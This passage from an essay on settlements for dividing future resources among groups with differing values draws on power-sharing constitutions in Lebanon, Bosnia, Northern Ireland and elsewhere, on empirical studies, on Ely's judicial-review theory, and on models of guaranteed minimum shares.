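A rule that nobody may transfer their share would make C a less attractive target, since C could not hand over any of its share. But it would also prevent the moral trades that Ord describes, such as C giving A 2 units to keep A's territory free of suffering. An arbiter who tried to allow such trades and forbid extortion would have to judge what A would otherwise have done, and A would have a strong incentive to lie about it.

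The groups could instead ban the worst acts everywhere, which would make threats to commit them less credible under either kind of settlement. This works for torture, which most people already oppose, but not for C's wilderness. A and B will never agree to ban building, so A could still threaten to build somewhere only because C loves it.

C could also try to commit itself never to give in. If A believed this, it would have nothing to gain from making threats. But the technology that let C make this commitment would also let A commit to carrying out its threats, and if both did so, the harm would happen. In 2018, Tobias Baumann proposed limiting the damage with a *surrogate goal*. An AI system acting for C would be built to care as much about preventing something harmless, such as a platinum sphere of one exact size, as about preventing suffering. If A found it easier to threaten to make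 the sphere, it would do that instead, and nobody would suffer if it carried out the threat. C might still give in, so a surrogate goal would protect the potential victims better than it protected C's 15 units.

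## Evidence from constitutions that share power between groups

Several countries' constitutions include guarantees for minorities, some of which have been in force for decades. Most protect ethnic or religious groups, and they divide political offices rather than resources such as stars. But their drafters faced a choice much like the one between fixed shares and open procedures, so their history gives some idea of how each design works after populations and loyalties change.

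Arend Lijphart began the study of power-sharing in the 1960s with countries such as Austria, Belgium and the Netherlands (Hoddie 2014, *Managing Conflict after Civil War*). John McGarry and Brendan O'Leary later distinguished two types. *Corporate* power-sharing names the groups, usually by ethnicity or religion, and gives each a fixed portion of offices or a veto. *Liberal* power-sharing names no groups and instead "rewards whatever salient political identities emerge in democratic elections", as McGarry and O'Leary put it (quoted in Juon and Bochsler 2022, *The two faces of power-sharing*). It usually relies on proportional elections, a low threshold for joining the cabinet, and supermajorities for important laws.

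In a parliament of 100 seats, corporate and liberal power-sharing might both start by giving group A 45 seats, B 40 and C 15. If support for C later falls to 5 percent, C keeps its 15 seats under the corporate rule but has only 5 under the liberal one. If a new group D wins 10 percent of the vote, it gets 10 seats under the liberal rule and none under the corporate one. Corporate power-sharing is therefore close to a share settlement for offices, and liberal power-sharing is close to a procedural settlement.

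### Lebanon's ratio

From 1943, Lebanon elected six Christian members of parliament for every five Muslims under an unwritten pact between its leaders. The president was always a Maronite Christian, the prime minister a Sunni Muslim and the speaker a Shia Muslim. The ratio was based on a 1932 census that counted slightly more Christians than Muslims. Lebanon has not held a census since, and the leaders who benefited from the old figures had good reason not to want one.

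By the 1970s Muslims were probably a majority, but the ratio of Christian to Muslim seats had not changed. Muslims' demand for a larger share was one cause of the civil war that began in 1975, along with the presence of armed Palestinian groups and foreign interference. The war lasted fifteen years and killed perhaps 150,000 people. The Taif agreement of 1989, which helped to end it, enlarged parliament to 108 seats, "shared equally between Christians and Muslims" (quoted in Fontana, Kartsonaki and colleagues, 2020, *The dataset of Political Agreements in Internal Conflicts (PAIC)*). The old parliament had 54 Christians and 45 Muslims, so Christians kept all their seats and Muslims gained nine. A country can always add seats to satisfy a group that has grown, but people dividing 100 units of resources would have to find more units.

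The equal split is now also out of date, since most estimates put Christians at about a third of Lebanon's citizens. It has partly succeeded in protecting a shrinking minority, because Christians still have half of parliament, which they would have lost under a purely proportional rule. C might want the same protection if it expected to lose followers. But Juon and Bochsler describe serious drawbacks. Party bosses hand out state jobs and favours within their own communities, and they draw electoral districts to keep rivals out. The Taif agreement also called for an end to religious quotas in all but the top public jobs, and eventually in politics altogether. The politicians who would have to abolish the political quotas hold their seats because of them, and have not abolished them.

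### Bosnia's reserved offices

The Dayton agreement, which ended the Bosnian war in 1995, created a presidency of one Bosniak, one Croat and one Serb. Each group also holds five of the fifteen seats in the upper house. Croats made up 15.4 percent of the population in the 2013 census, almost exactly C's proportion, so a group of C's size holds a third of the seats in both institutions and can block laws that threaten its vital interests.

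People outside the three groups could not stand for either body. Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, took Bosnia to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in 2009 that their exclusion was discrimination. Fifteen years after the judgment, Bosnia had still not amended its constitution. An amendment needs the support of politicians from the three groups, who would each be giving up some of their exclusive right to these seats.

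In 2014 the same court ruled in favour of Azra Zornić, who could not stand for election because she called herself simply a citizen and refused to declare herself a Bosniak, Croat or Serb. She objected to sorting candidates by ethnicity at all, and was not seeking a reserved seat for a fourth people. That makes her the closest of these plaintiffs to someone who holds a minority value. Founders who reserved offices for A, B and C would create the same difficulty for anyone who rejected their categories.

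Even the Croats have not always chosen their own member of the presidency. In the half of the country that Bosniaks and Croats share, each voter may vote for either the Bosniak or the Croat member, and Bosniaks far outnumber Croats. Željko Komšić has won the Croat seat four times, largely with Bosniak votes, and the main Croat parties say he does not represent them. C could prevent this by letting only its own members vote for its seat, but then someone would have to decide who belonged to C. That is already hard with ethnicity and may be impossible with a moral view, because thousands of A's supporters could claim to value wilderness just before an election.

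### Northern Ireland's two rules

Northern Ireland's 1998 agreement combines both types. The parties pick ministries in an order set by the d'Hondt method. Each pick goes to the party with the highest score, which is its number of seats divided by one more than the number of ministries it already has. If parties A, B and C had 45, 40 and 15 seats, A would pick first and B second. A's score would then drop to 22.5 and B's to 20, so they would also take the third and fourth picks. A and C would tie for the fifth with 15 each. C would therefore get one ministry if there were seven but none if there were four, and it would probably miss the most important ones.

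This formula has adapted well. In 1998 the largest parties on each side were moderate, the Ulster Unionists and the Social Democratic and Labour Party. Within ten years voters had replaced them with the Democratic Unionists and Sinn Féin, and the formula gave these parties their ministries without anyone rewriting the agreement. The Alliance Party, which belongs to neither side, won 17 of the 90 seats in 2022 and earned a ministry. It would have had none if the agreement had divided all the ministries between unionists and nationalists.

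The vetoes work differently, because members of the assembly register as unionist, nationalist or other, and some decisions need support from both unionists and nationalists. Depending on the test used, this means either a majority of each side or 60 percent of all votes, including at least 40 percent of each side. Alliance members count towards the total but not towards either side, so they cannot block anything by themselves. C would be in the same position if A and B were the two recognised sides.

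Northern Ireland's first minister and deputy first minister, one unionist and one nationalist, hold office jointly. If one resigns, the other loses office too, so either side can bring the government down. The government was suspended from 2002 to 2007. There was also no full government from 2017 to 2020, after Sinn Féin withdrew, or from 2022 to 2024, while the Democratic Unionists protested against post-Brexit trade rules. In total, Northern Ireland lacked a full government for about ten of the first 24 years of power-sharing.

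Large-scale violence did not return during these breakdowns, and McGarry and O'Leary give power-sharing much of the credit for ending it. But the default also mattered, because civil servants and the British government kept hospitals open and paid salaries whenever the parties walked out. If A and B could bring down the only authority that protected C's region, and no outside government was ready to replace it, a two-year boycott might give someone enough time to build there.

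### Guarantees that expired

South Africa's interim constitution entitled any party with at least 20 of the 400 seats in parliament to a proportional share of cabinet seats. After the first democratic election, in 1994, Nelson Mandela's African National Congress took 18 of the 27 ministries. The National Party, which had imposed apartheid, took six, and the mainly Zulu Inkatha Freedom Party took three. Parties with about 2 percent of the vote got no ministries. The guarantee was due to end with the next election, in 1999. The National Party could argue in cabinet but not block decisions. It left in 1996, soon after parliament adopted a permanent constitution without guaranteed cabinet seats.

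The party's vote fell from 20 percent in 1994 to 7 percent in 1999, and it dissolved in 2005. Yet the white minority it had mostly represented kept important protections, because the permanent constitution included a bill of rights and a court that could strike down laws. Graham, Miller and Strøm (2017), in *Safeguarding Democracy*, cite an argument that judicial review and strong property rights were critical to the country's stability. Property rights were worth most to people who already owned property, and they made it harder to undo the unequal distribution of land and wealth left by apartheid. C might accept a temporary place in government if courts would protect its territory afterwards, but it would need to receive the territory first.

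Fixed portions can have an end date as well. In 1957 Colombia's Conservative and Liberal parties, which had fought several civil wars, agreed to alternate the presidency and split the seats in congress evenly for sixteen years. *Crafting Peace* (Hartzell and Hoddie, 2007) uses the agreement as an example of how a shared government lets former enemies watch each other. The agreement ended the fighting between the two parties, but it formally shut everyone else out of power. Left-wing guerrilla groups formed in the 1960s, partly in response, and fought the state for decades, long after the agreement had ended.

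### Equal states in the US Senate

Every American state elects two senators, and under Article V of the Constitution no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. This is a rule about how to make decisions, but it works like a fixed share. In 1790 Virginia had about 13 times as many people as Delaware, and by the 2020 census California had 69 times as many as Wyoming. The 26 smallest states, with about 18 percent of the population, can elect a majority of the Senate.

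The US Senate protects people who live in small states, whatever they believe, but does little for a minority within a state. If groups A, B and C were each a state, C would have a third of the senators with 15 percent of the people, but if C's members were spread across fifty states and made up 15 percent of each, they might never elect a senator. In the 1920s and 1930s, southern senators used filibusters to block bills against lynching, and most of the Black citizens those bills would have protected could not vote.

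Article V's guarantee of equal votes in the Senate also doesn't protect a state's share of the total. Delaware had one thirteenth of the Senate's votes in 1790 and has one fiftieth today, because Congress kept admitting states. In 1889 Congress admitted the Dakota Territory as two states, which produced four senators instead of two. If each group in a settlement had an equal vote, A could split into three groups and triple its votes. C would need a veto over admissions as well as a guarantee of equality, and C could use that veto to keep out newcomers who deserved a vote.

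### Peace after civil wars

Individual cases can mislead, so political scientists have also compared many countries at once. In *Institutionalizing Peace*, Hartzell and Hoddie (2003) studied the 38 civil wars that ended in negotiated settlements between 1945 and 1998. They counted how many of four kinds of power (political, military, territorial and economic) each settlement shared or divided. Peace was more likely to last when a settlement covered more of them. Their 2007 book reports that fighting resumed after 13 of 38 negotiated settlements (34 percent) and 32 of 55 military victories (58 percent). They warn against reading too much into these percentages, because when their data ended some periods of peace had lasted fifty years and Kosovo's had lasted seven months.

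All but one of the 38 settlements shared power in some way, so the study compares more power-sharing with less and provides very little evidence about having none. Hartzell and Hoddie argue that leaders show they are serious about peace by making concessions that require sacrifice. If so, leaders who were already serious would make more concessions, and part of the lasting peace would be due to their commitment rather than the terms. Extensive power-sharing does not always bring peace. Rwanda's Arusha Accords required it between Hutu and Tutsi, and Hutu extremists who opposed it carried out the genocide of 1994.

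*Building bridges to peace* (Mueller and Rauh, 2024) addresses part of this problem. Governments usually sign such agreements in the middle of a conflict, when more violence is likely whatever they do. Mueller and Rauh therefore matched cases with a similar prior risk of conflict and compared how violence changed with and without an agreement. Across 440 agreements, power-sharing reduced the occurrence of violence by 8 percent and its intensity by 18 percent. For comprehensive agreements, which also covered courts and resources, the reductions were 10 and 30 percent, and in the working paper the effects grew over time. These gains are useful but modest, and they are averages over very different kinds of agreements.

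### Guaranteed places or limits on power

Graham and colleagues asked whether power-sharing helps democracies survive. They used data on 19 institutions in 180 countries and followed the world's democracies from 1975 to 2015. The institutions fell into three clusters. *Inclusive* rules guarantee groups a place in government, *dispersive* rules give power to regions, and *constraining* rules limit what anyone in power may do. The last column of the table covers democracies that had a civil war in the previous ten years. It shows how much their chance of surviving five more years changes when they move from a low score (10th percentile) to a high one (90th percentile).

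| Kind of rule | Examples | All democracies | After a civil war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | Reserved seats, mutual vetoes, compulsory coalitions | No clear effect | 8.3 percent higher |
| Dispersive | Regional taxes, police and elected governments | No clear effect | 19.7 percent lower |
| Constraining | Judicial review, secure judges, religious freedom | Clearly better survival | 20.9 percent higher |

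In the full sample, a democracy had a 95.1 percent chance of surviving the next five years. A one-standard-deviation increase in constraining rules raised this to 97.5 percent, roughly halving the risk of failure. Inclusive rules made a clear difference only after civil wars. They seemed to prevent sitting leaders from seizing full control, but not military coups or uprisings, perhaps because ministers from several groups can watch a president more easily than they can watch an army.

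The result suggests that courts and rights would serve C better than a guaranteed place in the cabinet, at least in peacetime. But the constraining index also includes bans on ethnic parties, and a similar ban on parties formed around a single moral view could abolish C's party while raising the country's score on the index. Courts can also only enforce written rights. For example, a guarantee of religious freedom would let C's members worship in a forest but would not stop A from cutting it down.

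The result for regional power is discouraging for people who hope that every group can simply govern itself. It does not show that separate communities are harmful in general, because regions often have their own armed forces after a war and a recent reason to use them. Graham and colleagues leave open whether the harm comes from drawing borders along ethnic lines.

### Fixed quotas compared with flexible rules

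Juon and Bochsler tested the distinction between corporate and liberal power-sharing using 138 ethnically diverse countries between 1945 and 2016. They scored each constitution from 0 to 1 on both types. Bosnia scored 0.93 for corporate power-sharing and 0.14 for liberal, while South Africa under its interim rules scored about 0.1 and 0.75. They then compared each country with itself over time, which removes the influence of country characteristics that don't change.

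The study's main measure of democracy also runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how free and fair elections are. A rise from 0 to 1 in liberal power-sharing was associated with a gain of 0.985 on this measure, and the same rise in corporate power-sharing with a loss of 0.339. A country that adopted South Africa's interim level of liberal rules would gain about 0.7, and one that adopted Bosnia's level of corporate rules would lose about 0.3. These are extrapolations, since very few countries ever change that much.

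The evidence that corporate rules do harm is less robust than the evidence that liberal rules do better than corporate ones. The harm almost disappears with a different measure of democracy, and one test that matched similar countries found a benefit instead. The advantage of liberal rules over corporate ones held up in every test, and it remained when Juon and Bochsler left proportional elections out of the index. Cammett and Malesky (2012) report a compatible result in *Power-Sharing in Post-Conflict Societies*. Of the power-sharing rules they studied, a form of proportional representation stood out for its association with lasting peace, which they attribute to better government and public services.

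Nigeria is Juon and Bochsler's main example of flexible rules. A presidential candidate must win at least a quarter of the vote in two thirds of the states, and the states' borders do not follow the main ethnic divisions. Parties therefore have to seek support outside their own regions. After several badly flawed elections, an opposition candidate won the presidency peacefully for the first time in 2015. But if the rule required a quarter of the vote in two of the three groups, a candidate could meet it with A and B and ignore C. Flexible rules encourage politicians to court groups that can help them win, and these may never include a small group with an unpopular view.

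### How far the evidence reaches

Researchers cannot assign constitutions to countries at random. Strøm, Gates and colleagues (2017) found in *Inclusion, Dispersion, and Constraint* that inclusive rules are common in countries that have been through a conflict, while constraining rules are rare there. A simple comparison would therefore make inclusive rules look worse than they are, because it would count the effects of earlier conflict against them. Statistical controls and matching help, but they cannot remove every difference in trust or military strength between countries that chose different rules.

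The data also describe what constitutions say, which can differ greatly from what happens in practice. Cyprus became independent in 1960 with a fixed division of offices between Greek and Turkish Cypriots. The Turkish Cypriots, about 18 percent of the population, had left the government by early 1964 and never returned. Yet Juon and Bochsler's index gives Cyprus 0.93 out of 1 for power-sharing as late as 2016, and Graham and colleagues list it as a leading example of inclusive rules. Hoddie reports that provisions for sharing military power were fully carried out in only half of 16 peace agreements that included them.

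Most of these settlements also depended on outsiders. In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, the political scientist Barbara Walter found that negotiations to end civil wars between 1940 and 1990 always succeeded when an outside power agreed to enforce the terms, and usually failed when none did. Syrian troops were in Lebanon for almost three decades. In Bosnia, an international official gained the power to impose laws and dismiss elected politicians. A settlement that covered all of humanity would have no outside power to enforce it, and systems such as treaty bots (AIs built to enforce an agreement) have never filled that role.

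These studies also measure peace and fair elections, which are different from what C wants. A country counts as a success if it avoids war and keeps holding elections, even if one of its minorities loses every decision it cares about. C is probably too small to start a war, so its disappointment might never show up in the data.

Ethnic groups also differ from groups that share a moral view. Most people inherit their ethnicity, and members of many ethnic groups live close together, so a state can give them a region or a school in their own language. A moral view can gain or lose half its followers in a generation, which makes a fixed quota harder to justify and a flexible rule more attractive. The Netherlands, one of Lijphart's first cases, has long experience with groups that share a moral view, since its Catholics, Protestants and socialists once had their own schools, newspapers and unions.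 Since 1917 the Dutch constitution has required the state to fund religious primary schools on the same terms as its own. Funding depends on the number of pupils, so each group's share adjusts as people's beliefs change. When Muslim and Hindu parents began founding schools in the 1980s, they could claim the money without a constitutional amendment. This works because Catholic and Muslim schools can each teach as they like, whereas C cares about what happens on everyone else's land.

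## Settlements that combine guaranteed minimums with open procedures

Most democratic constitutions leave nearly everything to elections but protect a few things, such as freedom of worship, from the majority. An agreement about the far future could likewise fix a small set of guarantees and leave the rest to open procedures. In their Forethought essay on compromise, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue for some guarantees of this kind. They want society to give a small fraction of all resources to the values that a small fraction would almost satisfy, and to work hard to prevent threats of terrible acts, even when that requires sacrifices.

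### Three kinds of floor

A floor can consist of reserved resources. In the three-group example, A, B and C might each receive 5 of the 100 units and then vote on the other 85. C could keep its 5 units wild however the vote went.

A guaranteed minimum can also be a ban on the worst outcomes, such as the rules against extreme suffering that Peter Barnett would add to separate shares. For some people, a ban would be worth more than any share. MacAskill describes a view on which good and bad things count separately and extra amounts of either matter less and less. On this view, if happy lives around a single star achieve half of all possible good, suffering around a single star does as much harm. Humanity could then settle ten billion trillion stars and still achieve no more than half of what it could have, because one star's worth of resources went to suffering. MacAskill's own view is less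 extreme, tentatively giving suffering four to ten times as much weight as happiness.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), another Forethought essay, argues that a modest share is enough for people with easily satisfied values only if other groups don't use their shares to produce bad things. But banning those things everywhere requires an authority that can enforce the ban on everyone. The same essay imagines a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1 percent to zero but make all later civilisation 5 percent less valuable. This would reduce the expected value of the future from 99 percent of what is possible to 95 percent. A ban on cruelty could likewise do more harm than good if enforcing it required inspecting every home and computer.

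The last kind of floor is a set of basic liberties that keep the open procedures working, such as free speech, fair elections and a right to leave with enough to live on. Except for the support given to those who leave, these liberties require few resources. Without them, A and B could stop C from trying to persuade anyone, and the vote over the 85 units would not really be open.

### Ely's defence of the political process

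John Hart Ely (1978), in *Toward a Representation-reinforcing Mode of Judicial Review*, asked when unelected judges may overrule an elected legislature. He answered that judges should make sure the political process is open to everyone and its benefits reach everyone, rather than pick out the most important goods and protect them from politics. Doerfler and Moyn (2022) describe this as an attempt to explain many, if not most, of the good things courts do as protections of democratic procedure.

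Ely built on a footnote in a 1938 Supreme Court case about the shipment of filled milk. In it, the Court suggested that judges might review more strictly laws that block the usual ways of repealing bad laws, and laws aimed at minorities that cannot defend themselves in politics. Ely thought the Court under Earl Warren, chief justice from 1953 to 1969, had done both when it protected political speech, required fairer electoral districts and acted against racial discrimination.

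C would mainly be interested in what Ely says about groups that can vote but keep losing. He writes that they "might just as well be disenfranchised". He doubts that a list of rights can protect them, because no finite list covers every way a majority can mistreat a minority. He prefers to tie the minority's treatment to the majority's own, which he calls "virtual representation". For example, an American state may not tax goods from other states more heavily than local goods. The rule doesn't cap the tax, but local manufacturers can vote and will resist a high one, which also protects out-of-state manufacturers, who can't vote there.

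This works when outsiders want the same things as insiders. A law that opened all 100 units to building would treat everyone alike, but only C would miss the wilderness. Before the American Revolution, Daniel Dulany of Maryland identified the same problem for the colonies. The British argued that Manchester paid taxes without electing anyone to Parliament, so the colonies could too. Dulany answered that a tax that oppressed Manchester would also fall on people who could vote, whereas a tax on America might not affect a single English voter.

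Critics of Ely object that deciding what to protect is already a judgment about values. Ely anticipated part of this objection. He accepted that people may value participation for its own sake, but he distinguished putting a particular good beyond politics from making sure that politics distributes goods fairly. He thought judges were especially suited to ensuring that fairness because they stand outside politics.

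That reply leaves open which losers deserve help. Burglars lose every vote on burglary law, and no court should rescue them. A judge who protects C but not burglars must form some opinion of what each group wants. Laurence Tribe, another constitutional scholar, raised this kind of objection in 1980. *Courts and comparative representation reinforcing theory* describes a newer school that has revised Ely's ideas in response to his critics.

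The objection seems right, but it applies to pure procedures too, because someone has to decide who may vote and what counts as a fair election. Every settlement contains some value judgments, though its drafters can at least keep them few and state them openly.

### Four settlements and three events

The table compares a floor with three alternatives by how many of the 100 units stay wild, which is what C cares about, and by what a new group, D, receives. D consists of digital minds; it has a fifth of the votes and wants resources for its own projects. A and B vote together at first and build on everything they control. Under the unanimity rule, A has already claimed 60 units, B 35 and C 5. A reliable authority enforces every agreement.

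| Settlement | At the start | B adopts C's view | C loses its bargaining power | D appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares of 45, 40 and 15 | 15 wild | 55 wild | 15 wild | 15 wild; D gets nothing |
| Majority rule | None wild | 100 wild | None wild | None wild; D gets a share if A or B needs its votes |
| Unanimity, with existing holdings as the default | 5 wild | 40 wild | 5 wild | 5 wild; D gets nothing unless someone gives it up |
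| Floor of 5 units per group, majority vote on the rest | 5 wild | 95 wild | 5 wild | 5 wild; D gets 5, and more if A or B needs its votes |

If B adopts C's view, the two have 55 percent of the votes, so C gains most under the settlement that leaves the most to majority vote. A loses everything under majority rule alone but keeps 5 units with a floor, so the largest group also has a reason to want one. These figures assume that B changes its mind early. If A and B have already built on 60 of the 85 open units by then, B and C can save only the remaining 25.

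C's best choice depends on how likely it is to persuade B in time. If the chance is *p*, C gets an average of 15 + 40*p* wild units from fixed shares, 5 + 90*p* from the floor and 100*p* from majority rule. If C values every unit equally, fixed shares are best for it when *p* is below 20 percent, the floor is best between 20 and 50 percent, and majority rule is best above 50 percent.

The same chance that B will change sides is a risk for A. If A and B divide the 85 units in proportion to their numbers, A gets 50 units under the floor settlement, but only 5 if B changes sides. If A also values every unit equally, it will prefer this settlement to a fixed 45 units only if it puts the chance of B changing sides below about 11 percent. So A and C will both choose the floor over fixed shares only if C thinks B is much more likely to change sides than A thinks it is.

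The table assumes that the agreement is enforced, so its figures don't change when C loses its bargaining power. C loses only the extras it could have bought with its labour or money, which A and B no longer have to provide. Without enforcement, the written terms might hardly matter. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Brian Tomasik suggests that the relevant measure for dividing a compromise is each side's chance of winning if it kept fighting for everything. If C's chance fell to 2 percent, it could expect about 2 units whichever agreement it had signed.

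D does better under a floor than under fixed shares, but giving every group a floor encourages groups to split. If A's 45 people registered as nine groups of five, they could claim 45 units in floors alone. Setting the floor per person removes that incentive. Dividing the same 15 units among 100 people would give each of them 0.15, but C would get only 2.25 units, and minds that can copy themselves could claim more by doing so.

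### How large a floor must be

People with easily satisfied values, such as a religious community that wants to preserve one valley, get most of what they want from a few units, while people with resource-hungry values gain about as much from the last unit as from the first. The table shows what C would achieve with different floors, as a percentage of what it would achieve with all 100 units.

| How C's value grows | 1 unit | 5 units | 15 units | Units needed for 90% |
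|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit supplies half of what is still missing | 50% | 97% | Over 99.9% | About 3.3 |
| With the square root of the units | 10% | 22% | 39% | 81 |
| In proportion to the units | 1% | 5% | 15% | 90 |

A floor of 5 units gives C almost everything it wants in the first row but only 5 percent of what it wants in the last. No small floor can fix this, and two groups that want a lot of resources can't both have 90 units.

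A guaranteed minimum for easily satisfied people can require only a tiny share of resources. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom discuss "super-beneficiaries", beings that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans do. Someone who wanted to maximise total well-being might give them everything. Shulman and Bostrom consider leaving 0.01 percent for humans, which would still give the super-beneficiaries 99.99 percent. If the resource were the sun's output, the human share would be about 100,000 times the energy of the sunlight that reaches Earth, on MacAskill's figure.

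It can be hard to tell which kind of value someone has. MacAskill points out that a person may care about the total amount of good in the universe, with each addition mattering less than the one before. If a great deal of good already exists elsewhere, humanity can change the total only slightly, and over that small range each unit matters about as much as the last. Suppose C's value grows with the square root of *all* wilderness, and a million units of wilderness exist where humans can never reach them. The first 5 units C secures then add almost exactly 5 percent of the value that 100 would. C's members therefore have to decide whether they care about all wilderness or only the wilderness that humans spare.

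Some wants also depend on what other people have. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of wanting to be the richest person alive. Anyone who achieves this is satisfied, but if many people want it, no amount of resources will satisfy them all.

### Too much protection or too little

Supporters of pure procedures can object that floors will multiply. If every cause can claim 5 units, twenty causes will leave nothing to vote on. A limit on the combined floors would prevent this but weaken each guarantee. With a limit of 15 units, C's floor would fall from 5 to 3.75 when D arrived.

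They can also object that a ban on suffering would lock in today's understanding of it. People may later learn that some AI systems suffer in ways nobody now recognises. The agreement could let future people define suffering, but a majority could then exclude minds whose suffering was inconvenient to acknowledge. It might be better to let an ordinary majority widen the ban and require near-unanimity to narrow it. People like C would still face a risk, because a majority that believed most wild animals suffer badly could widen the ban until it outlawed nature reserves.

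Supporters of full shares have the opposite complaint, that C gives up 10 units for a vote it will probably lose. They are right if C's view has little chance of spreading. But resource-hungry people can still benefit from units they do not own if the majority spends them on something everyone likes. In an example from Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future*, people spend all their resources on simulated copies of themselves and value another good, which everyone likes, only a thousandth as much. If they all fund that good together, each gets a million times as much of it and is a thousand times better off by their own standards. C's members might gain from the 85 units in this way if they also cared about something A and B liked, but they would not gain the wilderness they want, because A and B do not share that wish.

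Another worry is that a group with 5 units cannot defend them against groups with 95. A group with 15 is not much safer against 85, so either settlement needs an enforcer that the majority cannot control. In a passage that Ely quotes, James Madison warned that a power independent of society, such as this enforcer, might side with the majority against the minority or turn against both. He preferred a country with so many different groups that an unjust majority would rarely form. That might work for a settlement among fifty groups with shifting alliances, but C faces only A and B, which already agree with each other.
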